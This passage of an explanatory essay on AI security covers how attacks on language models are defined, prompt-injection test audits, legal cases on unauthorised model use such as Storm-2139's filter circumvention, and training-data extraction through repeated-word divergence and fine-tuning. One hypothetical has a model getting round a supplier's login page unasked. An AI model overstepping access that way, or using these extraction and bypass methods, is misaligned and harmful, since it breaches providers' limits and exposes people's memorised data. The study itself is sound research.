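This conflicts with NIST's position less than it appears to, because SEI is writing about violations, which are outcomes, while Tabassi and colleagues are defining attacks, which are acts. SEI even recommends that NIST adopt Shirey's definition of an attack, which requires an intentional act. If an employee in a woolly hat absent-mindedly follows a colleague through the guarded door, the policy has failed but nobody has attacked anything. It is an attack if a burglar knits a hat to defeat the camera and follows the same colleague. Deliberately fooling the pharmacy's camera with the hat is not an attack, because no security goal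 covers the accuracy of the customer count. That could change if the pharmacy began using the camera to enforce a legal limit on customers inside.

An attack need not be malicious, however. The student who wants the full solution to the garden problem to finish some homework and the novelist who gets round a content filter to finish a chapter both intend to defeat a restriction. If the definition required malice, it would exclude them, and companies would have to judge a person's character from a few lines of text. The drawback of the broader definition is that it gives many harmless people an accusatory label.

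Motive matters more when a company is deciding how to respond to a user. Vassilev and colleagues suggest that companies monitor how people use their models and consider banning users whose intentions appear malicious. A company might reasonably ban someone who tried to steal customer records but only warn the novelist. Engineers planning a defence don't need to know anyone's motive, because they can assume somebody will eventually want to exploit the weakness.

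The person who submits an attack may not be the adversary. *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (Brauchler, 2024), a paper from the security firm NCC Group, describes attackers who find an input that reliably makes a model misbehave and then trick other people into submitting it. A log would show the harmful message coming from the victim's account, even though the victim intended no violation and the adversary may never have accessed the system.

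### How strong an adversary to assume

Many machine-learning researchers follow Kerckhoffs in assuming a very capable adversary, one with the model's weights, its training data or unlimited queries. A system that withstands such an attacker should also withstand a weaker one. Critics argue that such attackers have little in common with real ones.

For *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse and colleagues surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry. They compared the requirements of the six kinds of attack that researchers study most with how the respondents' organisations use AI. All six threat models applied to some real systems, but researchers often assumed that attackers had information that outsiders can seldom get in practice.

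Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) make a similar complaint in *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*. A gradient here is calculated from a model's weights and shows which small changes to an input would most increase the model's error. The paper combines three real-world case studies with a review of 88 research papers from leading security conferences. In one case study, phishing pages got past a commercial detector through simple tricks, such as blurring or cropping a company's logo, that require no knowledge of machine learning. Apruzzese and colleagues want threat models to include the costs of attack and defence, because an attacker with a cheap method has no reason to use an expensive one.

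EchoLeak supports them to some extent, since the email relied on careful wording and links. But a threat model based only on what attackers have done so far has a weakness, because attackers respond to defences. For example, attackers who evade a detector by blurring a logo will need another method once the detector learns to recognise blurred logos.

Defences against prompt injection have already failed in this way. Shaw cites work by Zhan and colleagues, who tailored attacks to each of eight defences against indirect prompt injection and succeeded more than half the time. Vassilev and colleagues describe the same pattern across the field, where new defences look very powerful until someone tries an unforeseen attack. They recommend that researchers who propose a defence also try to break it.

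Attackers may also need less inside knowledge than the surveys suggest. In *SoK: Analyzing Adversarial Examples*, Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024) reviewed attacks on image classifiers and sorted them by what the attacker knew. Knowledge of the model itself helped most, but attackers without it could make up much of the difference with information about the training data or process. For language models, Vassilev and colleagues note that attack strings computed from the weights of a freely downloadable model can also work on closed models. Once one person publishes such a string, attackers who never compute gradients themselves can copy and paste it.

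Even so, poor measurement can make attackers look stronger than they are. Shaw audited a test suite for indirect prompt injection and found that 39 of its 43 planted instructions never reached the agent. The suite also counted an attack as successful whenever the agent used the tool the attacker wanted, even if the agent used it for the user's own task. On one set of recorded runs, this method gave a success rate of 21.7%, but the rate was 1.2% when Shaw checked what the agent had done with the tool. One small model's reported rate fell from 62.8% to zero in the corrected test, although the model read the planted text in 41 of the 43 attacks.

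Shaw also ran the corrected test on a more capable model, GPT-5.6-terra, with no added defence, and one of the 43 attacks succeeded. Shaw does not treat this as proof that the model is secure, because the planted instructions were fixed in advance and nobody adapted them after seeing them fail. Protecting against a stronger adversary can also interfere with legitimate tasks. When Shaw had a second model vet every action, the failure rate on those tasks rose to 11.5%. Security did not improve, but there had been only one successful attack to prevent, so the test could not show much benefit.

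How strong an adversary to assume depends on the decision being made. A company with a week to improve its chatbot should begin with easy attacks that people already use, and critics of academic threat models are right about this case. A researcher who claims that a defence works needs to test it against someone who knows how it works and has time to look for a way around it. Otherwise the claim may hold only until the defence is popular enough for attackers to find it worth studying.

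### The model as a threat actor

The model itself may belong on the list of adversaries. Brauchler writes that a model can be an asset, a security control or a "threat actor", the security industry's term for a person or group that might cause harm. A model doesn't need aims of its own to be treated as a threat actor. If outsiders can write what it reads, they may be able to direct what it does, so Brauchler advises companies to deny it anything they would deny an attacker. A case without an outside attacker is harder to classify. Suppose a company asks a model to collect prices from a supplier's website, and the model gets round a login page without being told to. By the usual definition this is not an attack, because no person or organisation is trying to violate a security goal, and whether a model can intend to do so is disputed. Someone drawing up a threat model doesn't have to settle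 that question, because an adversary can be an assumption made for the analysis. A website's owner has the same reason to plan for an unwanted action whether a person or a program carries it out.

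## When is use of a model unauthorised?

It is much harder to see where permission ends with a chatbot that anyone can open than with a system behind a login page. People call the use of a model unauthorised for at least four reasons: the user has no right to the account or key, breaks the terms of use, circumvents a technical restriction, or gets the model to act against its instructions. One act can involve all four, but each can also occur alone, as some minor misuses of the tutoring chatbot show.

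| Reason | Example | Why the other reasons don't apply |
|---|---|---|
| No right to the account | An outsider logs in with a student's password and asks for a hint | The outsider never agreed to any terms, and the chatbot gives hints to everyone |
| Broken terms | A student sells hints to classmates, which the terms forbid | The account is the student's own, and the chatbot works as intended |
| Circumvented restriction | A student clears the browser's stored data to get past a limit of 30 questions a day | The terms don't mention the limit, and every answer is an ordinary hint |
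| Model acting against its instructions | A student talks the chatbot into giving a full solution | The terms don't mention solutions, and no filter checks the answers |

NIST would merge the last two rows, since it counts system prompts as technical restrictions in its category of misuse enablement. Keeping them apart is useful for legal purposes, because a filter is a separate program that can block an answer whatever the model does, while an instruction works only if the model follows it.

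### Stolen keys and Storm-2139

The clearest cases involve stolen credentials. Companies that sell access to models usually identify a customer by an API key, a long string of characters that the customer's software sends with each request. Anyone who copies the key can send requests in the customer's name.

Microsoft rents out OpenAI's models through its Azure OpenAI Service, which customers can access with keys. In late July 2024, according to ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services*, Microsoft discovered that outsiders had collected customers' keys from public websites and were using them to generate illicit content. That December, Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia, and the court allowed it to seize a website that the group relied on. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) names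 four defendants, from Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and calls the network Storm-2139.

Some members wrote the software, some adapted it and supplied it, often at several price levels, and others used it to make the images. Many were sexual images of celebrities who had not consented. After the court documents became public in January 2025, members posted personal details of Microsoft's lawyers online. Several suspected members also emailed the lawyers to blame one another.

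Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) distinguishes gaining access with stolen keys from what people did with that access. It accuses the group of getting into Azure with other people's credentials, and also of circumventing Azure's filters, which check both the request and the result for categories such as violence and sexual content. Four of the users made prohibited images. Microsoft also sued three others who had gained unlawful access, although it found no sign that they had made anything its terms prohibit. Even an ordinary image, such as the complaint's example of an astronaut riding a horse, would have involved unauthorised access if made with a stolen key.

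### Breaking the rules with a valid account

Paying customers can also do things the provider has forbidden. Microsoft's customer agreement, which the complaint quotes, does not allow them to "reverse engineer, decompile, or disassemble" a product or "work around any technical limitations" in it. OpenAI's terms of use from December 2024 prohibited reverse engineering, automated extraction of data or output, and bypassing safety measures. Under terms like these, a customer who circumvents a filter breaks the contract.

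A customer can break a model's terms of use without circumventing a restriction. Microsoft gives some approved customers full control over their content filters, but its code of conduct prohibits the same content whatever the filter settings. An approved customer who turns off the filter for sexual content has permission to do so, but still breaks the terms by generating pornography. A customer without approval who gets the same picture past a working filter both breaks the terms and circumvents a restriction.

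A model can also act against its instructions without anyone breaking the terms. Suppose an airline tells its chatbot to discuss only flights, and a passenger gets a pancake recipe out of it. The chatbot has gone against its instructions, but the airline's terms probably don't forbid asking for recipes.

### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The main American law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1984. It originally covered only a narrow set of government and financial computers, but now covers almost any computer connected to the internet. Prosecutors can bring criminal charges under it, and a victim who loses at least $5,000 within a year can sue. Its best-known provision covers anyone who intentionally accesses a computer "without authorization", or who "exceeds authorized access", and thereby obtains information.

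The first phrase applies to people with no permission to use the computer, such as someone with a stolen key. The second applies to people who have some permission, and courts disagreed for years about how far that permission extended. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) recounts that many courts held that people exceeded their authorised access if they did anything the computer's owner had forbidden. Website owners could therefore use an anti-hacking law against anyone who broke their terms of service.

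The Supreme Court rejected this reading in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police officer had taken money to look something up in a police database, in what turned out to be an FBI sting. The officer had permission to use the database, but only for police work. Six of the nine justices sided with the officer (Mann, *Diverse six-justice majority rejects broad reading of computer-fraud law*).

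Much of the argument concerned the word "so". Under the statute, people exceed their authorised access if they use it to obtain information that they are not entitled "so" to obtain. Project DISCO's *So, the Supreme Court Preserves Security Research from the CFAA* explains that the majority took "so" to mean through the access the person had been given. The officer could obtain the record through that access, so the corrupt purpose made no difference. Justice Amy Coney Barrett's opinion calls the test a "gates-up-or-down inquiry". A person either can or cannot enter a computer system, and the same is true of each area inside it, such as a folder or database. Someone with access to an area does not violate this part of the CFAA by misusing the information in it.

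The court did not say what counts as a gate. ABA Journal's *Supreme Court takes a byte out of computer crime law* notes that Barrett left open whether the limit has to be technical. An analysis in Lawfare cites a footnote linking the court's test to the CFAA's ban on selling passwords, which suggests that a gate is something like a login. If so, the test would treat using a stolen API key as unauthorised access, but not a customer's use of the model in breach of the terms.

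### Is a prompt a way through a gate?

Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar's *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?* (2024) applies the test to prompts that make a model misbehave. It treats the case as easy if the user had no right to use the model. Such a user is liable for obtaining any information from the model, even with good intentions.

It is much harder to say whether a user with a valid account is liable for getting a chatbot to reveal private training data. The answer depends on whether the model is a different "area" from the chat window, and *Van Buren* supports both views. Some passages refer to *entering* an area. On this reading, the user has not entered a new area by typing into a window that was open to everyone. Albert and colleagues compare the user to a thief who talks through a closed door and fools someone inside into revealing a secret. Other passages refer to *obtaining*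 information from areas that are "off limits", which a user might do without leaving the chat window. Even then, it is unclear whether "off limits" refers to a password, a safety filter or a line in the terms of service. Albert and colleagues conclude that the case for liability is reasonable but not definitive.

The case for liability draws on the resemblance to SQL injection, which the legal scholar Orin Kerr considers unauthorised and illegal even though the attacker uses a form that is open to the public. But a database's owner can set separate permissions for each table of records, and a language model has nothing comparable. If a model has memorised a recipe and someone's home address, it produces both through the same calculation on the same weights, so it's difficult to say when the user crossed from one area into another.

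Albert and colleagues also consider the theory that a model is just a more powerful database with no separate areas, and they think it would widen liability. It seems more likely to narrow liability, because a user with permission to query the only area would have no off-limits area to enter.

*The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* reads *Van Buren* to mean that people do not violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) by misusing a site they may lawfully access. But *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) calls the CFAA's application to attacks on AI a significant open question.

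A separate part of the CFAA covers people who knowingly send a "program, information, code, or command" and intentionally cause damage, which means impairing the integrity or availability of data or a system. Courts have generally held that disclosing information is not enough, though disrupting a service can be. One federal appeals court accepted that a union had caused damage with a campaign that interfered with a company's calls and emails. A chatbot user with a valid account could therefore be liable under this provision for disabling the service for everyone else, without being liable for extracting its secrets. A user might also argue that the Constitution protects a prompt in plain English as speech, and Albert and colleagues think judges may be more receptive to this argument than they would be for computer code.

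Indirect prompt injection is the hardest kind of attack to fit under the law, even though the attacker is clearly the adversary in security terms. In an attack like EchoLeak, the attacker never logs in to the assistant, and the employee who logs in intends no harm. Albert and colleagues therefore doubt that the CFAA's access provisions cover the attacker. A court could treat the innocent user as the attacker's tool, but Albert and colleagues call this a novel theory.

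### Rulings in 2025 and 2026

Lawsuits by OpenEvidence, a medical AI company, might have settled some of this. In 2025 OpenEvidence accused a rival, Pathway, of using stolen credentials and then trying to trick OpenEvidence's system into revealing its instructions. Pathway (2025) replied that the CFAA does not apply to public websites. OpenEvidence dropped the suit that October, before any ruling, after Doximity, which it was suing separately, bought Pathway (Bloomberg Law, *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition*, 2025). OpenEvidence and Doximity were still exchanging accusations in November (Law360, *OpenEvidence Inc. v. Doximity, Inc. et al*, 2025).

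Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser with an assistant that can find and buy things on Amazon for its user. The assistant sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep its AI products out of the store. In March 2026 a district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, on the grounds that the assistant had the account holders' permission but not Amazon's.

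The federal appeals court for the western states reversed this in August. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, Smith (2026) held for the court that the user accesses Amazon's computers and the assistant is only a tool. Perplexity's servers never communicate directly with Amazon's. The CFAA is mainly a criminal law, so judges resolve real ambiguities in favour of the accused, and Smith also worried that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary shoppers to prosecution. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left the ruling in place in September.

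The court did not decide whether the user's permission or Amazon's mattered, because it had already found that Perplexity was unlikely to have accessed anything. It added that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) warns developers that agents which don't go through the user's computer carry more legal risk. The legal outcome of a purchase could then depend on which computer sent the request, though that has little to do with whether Amazon agreed to it.

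This reasoning could help or hurt an attacker who plants instructions. If the user whose session it is counts as the one gaining access, an attacker who hijacks the assistant from outside may escape this part of the CFAA. But Smith left open whether a company could control an assistant so closely that the company itself gained access. Someone who secretly redirects an assistant against its user's wishes has a stronger kind of control than Perplexity had when it helped people buy what they had asked for.

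Courts have also begun to decide which technical restrictions count as access controls under a different law, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which prohibits circumventing technology that controls access to copyrighted works. In December 2025, a federal judge in New York ruled on claims by the publisher Ziff Davis in *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Stein, 2025). The central finding was that a company does not violate this ban by ignoring robots.txt, a file in which a website asks automated programs to stay away from certain pages (Sookman, 2025). Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) summarises a case in which another district court found that CAPTCHAs and bot-detection systems do qualify as access controls, even when human visitors can see the same content.

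A filter that blocks a chatbot's answer resembles a CAPTCHA, while an instruction in the system prompt resembles robots.txt, because it has no effect unless the software reading it complies. The analogy is loose, since a website owner writes robots.txt for strangers' programs and a developer writes a system prompt for their own product. A refusal learned in training is even harder to classify, because it is part of the product but is not a separate barrier.

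State laws can go further than the CFAA. Geiger and Chopra, in *Virginia Supreme Court Expands Computer Crime Law*, warn that a November 2024 ruling makes any unauthorised use of a computer a crime in Virginia. Someone whose access was authorised under *Van Buren* may therefore still have broken Virginia law.

### The European wording

Article 15(5) of the EU's AI Act sets a requirement for the system instead of a penalty for the attacker. High-risk AI systems, such as those that mark exams or screen job applicants, must withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance" by exploiting vulnerabilities. The same paragraph lists poisoned training data, deceptive inputs and attacks on confidentiality among the problems that developers should address where appropriate.

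The wording covers manipulated outputs directly, whereas under the CFAA a court would first have to find access or damage. But the paragraph doesn't explain who gives authorisation or who counts as a third party. Suppose a school uses an AI system to mark essays. A student who hides an instruction in an essay for a better grade is plausibly an unauthorised third party, because the school operates the system. A teacher who uses a staff account to do the same for a favourite student is harder to call a third party, although the school is unlikely to have authorised it. An engineer would want the system to resist both attempts.

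### Did *The New York Times* hack ChatGPT?

In December 2023 *The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement. Its evidence included chatbot answers that reproduced its articles almost word for word. Two months later, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss parts of the case. As Albert and colleagues recount, OpenAI said the newspaper had "hacked" ChatGPT with "deceptive prompts" that violated its terms of use. OpenAI also alleged that the *Times* had paid someone to exploit a bug, according to IPWatchdog's *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive* (2025). Ian Crosby, a lawyer for the newspaper, answered that the *Times* had simply used OpenAI's products to look for evidence of copying.

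OpenAI accused the *Times* of breaking its terms and making the model behave in a way OpenAI had not intended. The accusation did not depend on a stolen account. On the narrow reading of *Van Buren*, neither act would legally be hacking. OpenAI made the accusation in response to a copyright suit, not as a claim of its own under the CFAA.

The accusation mattered to the copyright dispute because it concerned how easily people can get articles out of ChatGPT. If that takes elaborate tricks, few readers will do it to avoid paying for a subscription, and the newspaper's case is much weaker than if an ordinary question is enough. But a prompt can break the terms of use and still be easy to write, so showing that a prompt broke the terms doesn't show that the articles are hard to get.

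In April 2025 Stein, also the judge in this case, allowed much of it to continue. The Fashion Law's *New York Times Clears First Legal Hurdle in Lawsuit Against OpenAI* reports that the judge cited the nearly identical outputs in the complaints when refusing to dismiss the claim that OpenAI and Microsoft had contributed to infringement by users. The ruling did not settle the argument about hacking, because at that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides only whether they would support a claim.

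Better evidence may come from logs of ordinary conversations, which could show how often ChatGPT reproduces articles for people who are not trying to prove that it does. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* describes a dispute in which the newspapers and other plaintiffs asked for 120 million logs. OpenAI offered 20 million with personal information removed, and a judge has since ordered it to hand over that number.

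### Who may test a model?

Researchers who look for weaknesses often have to do what the terms forbid. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* points out that the CFAA has no exemption for them. The US Justice Department announced in 2022 that it would no longer prosecute good-faith security research, but Albert and colleagues note that this is only a departmental policy, which could change at any time. The policy also leaves companies free to sue.

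Cyberlaw Clinic's *Clinic Publishes Update to Security Researcher’s Guide to Legal Risk* (2024) announced a new version of a guide by Sunoo Park and Kendra Albert that takes *Van Buren* into account. Park and Albert write that researchers do not violate the CFAA if everything they access on other people's devices is public or open to them through their own valid credentials. This is reassuring for someone testing a chatbot from a personal account, but it remains unclear whether a prompt can reach an "area" that the account does not cover.

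Even a weak legal claim can cause trouble for researchers. In 2008, students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology planned a conference talk on how to ride Boston's subway for free. The transit authority argued that the talk itself would be a transmission of damaging information under the CFAA. The judge was sceptical at a hearing, but the case settled without a written opinion, so it gives later researchers little protection.

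*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that AI companies make two voluntary commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, companies would not take legal action against researchers who evaluate models in good faith and in the public interest, as long as the researchers follow established practices for disclosing vulnerabilities. Under a technical safe harbour, companies would not close researchers' accounts for this work. The technical safe harbour is necessary because a company can stop a project within minutes by suspending an account, without going to court. More than 350 other researchers and experts later signed an open letter with a similar request.

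Some companies already offered researchers legal protection, but Meta and Anthropic reserved the right to decide "at the sole discretion" of the company whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Longpre and colleagues think changing this is the most important condition of a legal safe harbour. Microsoft similarly chooses which customers may modify its content filters.

The objection to letting a provider define authorisation is that it then also decides who may test its product. It could approve friendly researchers and treat a critic's identical prompts as an attack, and the public would then hear mostly from the people it had approved. Companies do have reason to want some control, because anyone caught making prohibited images could claim to have been doing research, and the company cannot know their intent. But it can check whether they reported the flaw privately, copied no more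 data than necessary and avoided spreading dangerous results. An outside reviewer with no stake in the product could check the same things.

The provider's permission may not be enough, because a test can reveal information that matters to other people. If a researcher gets a model to repeat private letters from its training data, the provider may regard the test as unauthorised, while the people who wrote the letters may be glad to learn that the model contains them. The writers may also object to the researcher reading their letters.

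## When is getting training data out of a model an attack?

Getting training data out of a model is an attack when someone deliberately uses the model to obtain text they are not supposed to have. It is not an attack when the same text comes out during a developer's test or in response to a user's innocent question. A model can only reveal training data it has memorised, so estimates of what an attacker could get begin with measurements of memorisation.

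### Extractable and discoverable memorisation

In their copyright essay *The Files Are in the Computer*, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2025) say that a model has memorised a piece of training data if someone could reconstruct from the model an exact or nearly exact copy of a substantial portion of it. Knowing that Paris is the capital of France doesn't count, and neither does imitating an author's style. Many experiments count only word-for-word copies of a minimum length, measured in tokens, the words and fragments of words that a model processes. Fifty tokens is about 38 English words.

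*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) defines two kinds of memorisation. A passage from the training data is *extractably memorised* if an adversary without access to that data can construct a prompt that makes the model generate exactly that passage. It is *discoverably memorised* if the model generates exactly that passage when prompted with the text that immediately precedes it in the training data.

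Suppose the transcripts used to train the tutoring chatbot include the sentence "My brother has been in hospital since Monday, so I missed the lesson on factorising." If an engineer at the provider enters the words up to "Monday" and the model supplies the rest, the second half of the sentence is discoverably memorised. If a stranger who has never seen the transcripts enters a few words from an encyclopaedia and gets the whole sentence, the sentence is extractably memorised. A real test would use a longer passage, since a model could guess a short one.

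The definition of extractable memorisation describes an attack, because it includes an adversary who obtains text they didn't have. Discoverable memorisation is mainly a measurement, because the tester already has the training text and learns only whether the model can complete it. Earlier studies found that many models could complete roughly 1% of their training data when given about 50 tokens of context.

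Nasr and colleagues compared discoverable memorisation with what an attacker could extract from GPT-Neo 6B, an open model with public training data. The model had discoverably memorised 5,010 sequences in their sample. They extracted a little over a third of these by feeding the model random snippets of Wikipedia and collecting several hundred billion tokens of output. They also extracted 618 sequences that the test for discoverable memorisation had missed. The test is therefore a useful guide to what an attacker could get, but not a strict upper limit.

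Supplying the true beginning of a passage can also be an attack. *Towards More Realistic Extraction Attacks* (More, Ganesh and Farnadi, 2024) treats it as one, because an adversary may have part of a text, such as the first page of a confidential letter, and want the rest. The paper's adversary can also reword the prompt and try several sizes and versions of the same model. Longer prompts usually recover more text, but some passages came out only with a shorter prompt, a smaller model or an earlier version. Combining the results as much as doubled the amount extracted, so a developer who tests one prompt on one version may underestimate what a persistent attacker could recover.

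### Counting the attempts

A chatbot can give different answers to the same question because it usually picks each token at random, favouring the more likely ones. Tests of discoverable memorisation tend to use greedy sampling, which always picks the most likely token, so a single attempt gives a yes-or-no result.

*Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) shows that this method can miss text the model is quite likely to produce. In one example, greedy sampling reproduced the first 36 tokens of a 50-token passage but got the next one wrong, because the correct token was only the second most likely. With random sampling, the model had a 16.2% chance of producing the whole passage on each attempt.

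They call a passage (n, p)-discoverably extractable if a model that receives its true beginning has a probability of at least p of producing it at least once in n independent attempts. Here p is a probability, not a prompt. If the chance of success on one attempt is p<sub>z</sub>, the chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p<sub>z</sub>)<sup>n</sup>. The condition is therefore

$$1-(1-p_z)^n \ge p, \qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad n \ge \frac{\log(1-p)}{\log(1-p_z)}$$

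For the passage with a 16.2% chance, four attempts give slightly better than even odds of success, and 14 attempts give more than 90%. Researchers can calculate p<sub>z</sub> without making these attempts, by multiplying the probabilities the model assigns to each correct token in turn. If a model gives each of 50 tokens a probability of 96%, the probability of the whole passage is 0.96<sup>50</sup>, or about 13%.

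The measured extraction rate depends heavily on the method used. Hayes and colleagues tested models on 10,000 examples from the emails of Enron, a collapsed energy company. Greedy sampling extracted 1.3% of them from the model Pythia 2.8B, but with enough attempts the rate rose to 9.04%. For the larger Pythia 12B, the figures were 3.07% and 16.07%. Greedy sampling can also overstate the risk from someone who makes only a few attempts. When a passage counted as extracted only if the chance of getting it was at least 50%, it took more than 17 attempts per passage to reach the greedy rate on Pythia 2.8B.

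Chance explains little of the result. Hayes and colleagues checked whether a model would produce emails by chance if it got enough attempts, using emails it had never seen. Even with 500,000 attempts per email, only 0.3% of these met the 90% standard, compared with 4.4% of the emails from the training data.

Hayes and colleagues deliberately don't recommend values for n and p, because a leaked phone number matters more than a leaked stock phrase. A developer could base n on the adversary's budget and enforce it by limiting queries. Someone looking for a credit card number needs the model to produce it only once, since they can check in other ways whether it is real. *PrivacyGuard* (2025), a framework for privacy audits, includes the same measure, and *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies it to models that generate text by a different process.

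### The divergence attack of 2023

In their first test of ChatGPT, Nasr and colleagues prompted the chat model, gpt-3.5-turbo, with random snippets of text and collected 50 million tokens of output. Only 0.02% of those tokens belonged to a 50-token passage copied from known web text, compared with at least 0.85% for a related OpenAI model that was not tuned for conversation. This suggested that the chat model had memorised plenty of text but rarely reproduced it because of its training as an assistant.

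In July 2023 they found a way around that training. When they asked the chat model to repeat a single word indefinitely, it did so several hundred times and then "diverged", producing text unrelated to the task. Much of this text was nonsense, but some was an exact copy of training data.

OpenAI had not published the training data, so Nasr and colleagues needed another way to recognise it. They combined four public collections of training text, mostly from the web, into a nine-terabyte set and built a sorted index so that a computer could search it quickly. They counted an output as memorised if it shared at least 50 consecutive tokens with this set. To choose the threshold, they measured the accidental overlap between the set and news articles written after the collections. Apart from direct quotations, they found no overlap longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled that number to be safe.

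The researchers recovered more than 10,000 different passages for $200 in query fees. ChatGPT produced training data at 150 times the rate it had under the earlier method. The longest passage, a website's terms of service, was over 4,000 characters long. Others included paragraphs from novels, the whole of Poe's poem "The Raven" and a person's email signature with contact details. The researchers checked 15,000 outputs for personal information, and 16.9% contained some that the model had memorised.

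These figures undercount the memorised text. The researchers searched the web by hand for 494 outputs and found 150 of them, but only 70 were in the nine-terabyte set. More importantly for security, the automated check can confirm only text that is already public. The experiment proves that the method recovers training data, but it doesn't directly show that anyone obtained a secret. The method isn't restricted to public text, however, and if the model had memorised private messages, the check would have missed them.

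Nasr and colleagues describe most of their work as a measurement study rather than an attack, because an attacker also needs to tell real training data from invented text. A list of a thousand addresses is of little use if most are fictional. They therefore used a membership test to pick out likely training data, and found more than 30% of the selected outputs by manually searching the web. They call this high precision, which seems generous, although some of the rest may have been training data that was not on the web.

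Their results also show how a developer could miss the problem. They gave the chat model the true beginning of each of the 1,000 longest passages they had extracted. It completed the last 50 tokens correctly in only 3.5% of cases, compared with 75% for the related model without conversational training. A developer who tested only the chat model for discoverable memorisation would have concluded that it was fairly safe, even though it had already produced all of those passages in response to a different prompt.

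### Why a repeated word derails a model

Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, trace the effect to the way models treat the first token of a text. A language model processes text in layers. In an attention layer, it computes a weighted average of information from the tokens so far. The first token tends to receive a very large weight, whatever it is. Researchers call this an attention sink, and it seems to help models write fluently.

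In LLaMa-2, an open model from Meta, the process has two stages. The first attention layer marks the first token as different from the rest. A neuron in a later part of the model responds to the mark by adding very large values to the model's representation of that token, and subsequent layers then attend heavily to it.

Repetition disrupts the first stage. The average over a long run of identical tokens is almost the same as the average for one such token at the start of a text, because the few words before the run carry less weight as it grows. Yona and colleagues prove that, as the run grows, the model's representation of the last copy approaches that of the same token standing alone. The model therefore marks the copies as if each were the first token, and its output diverges. This fits an earlier observation by Nasr and colleagues, who could make ChatGPT diverge only with single-token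 words.

Yona and colleagues tested the explanation by switching off the neuron, which shrank the unusually large values for both the first token and the repeated ones. They also developed a correction that stops the divergence without harming the model's general performance.

Their account explains why a model abandons the task better than it explains why ChatGPT then recited training data. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando et al., 2025), the conference version of the 2023 paper, reports tests on 12 open models. All of them diverged, but they almost never produced memorised text. The largest LLaMA model tested did so in fewer than 0.14% of cases. ChatGPT may have recited its training data because OpenAI trained it on the same text many times, though the 2023 paper offers this only as speculation.

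The researchers reported the flaw to OpenAI on 30 August 2023 and waited 90 days before publishing. OpenAI has since patched that particular attack. But a defence that only detects repeated words would be incomplete, because Yona and colleagues produced the same effect with a mixture of similar tokens.

### Extraction without divergence

Making a model diverge is a way to extract training data, but people can also do it without that aim. In August 2023 several other researchers independently noticed that repetition made ChatGPT diverge, but they weren't trying to extract anything and didn't realise that some of the resulting text was training data. Whether that was an attack depends on whether it violated a security goal of OpenAI's, such as keeping the chatbot to its intended behaviour. A user who makes a chatbot produce nonsense out of boredom has probably only wasted some computing time.

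An attacker can also extract data by fine-tuning a model instead of making it diverge. OpenAI sells a fine-tuning service, which trains a model further on a customer's own examples. Nasr and colleagues used 1,000 examples to teach chat models to continue a text from its first few words, as a model does before it is trained as an assistant. This cost $3 for GPT-3.5 and $30 for GPT-4. They then gave each model 1,000 short snippets from Wikipedia and counted the outputs that contained at least 50 tokens of known web text, excluding anything from the fine-tuning examples.

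| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning on ordinary documents | After fine-tuning on text from the divergence attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.29% | 10.23% | 23.73% |
| GPT-4 | 0.97% | 11.49% | 20.46% |
| LLaMA2-Chat (70B) | 0% | 0.4% | 3.71% |

The divergence attack had not worked on GPT-4, but fine-tuning did. Nasr and colleagues expect the fine-tuning attack to be harder to prevent, because a customer who fine-tunes a model to continue documents is using the service much as OpenAI designed it. In NIST's terms, the attacker has model control as well as query access, even though the weights stay on the provider's servers, because the provider adjusts them on request.

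The researchers extracted much less training data when they tried repetition on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. The model diverged in 44% of 3,750 attempts, but they recovered text from only 23 training documents, at a cost of $113.

### Books and newspaper articles

Fine-tuning also let Nasr and colleagues target particular works. They gave a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 the beginnings of excerpts from published books and checked whether it continued them word for word. It reproduced at least 50 tokens for 4% of the excerpts and at least 75 tokens for 2.5%. They didn't know which of the books OpenAI had trained on, so the rate for books in the training data could be higher. A fine-tuned GPT-4 reproduced more, including portions of several *New York Times* articles.

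In work from 2025, A. Feder Cooper and colleagues extracted passages of *The Great Gatsby* from models with downloadable weights by prompting them with other passages from the novel (discussed in Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues, 2026, *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright*). Some of the tests counted near matches as well as exact ones, because changing a few words doesn't necessarily avoid copyright infringement.

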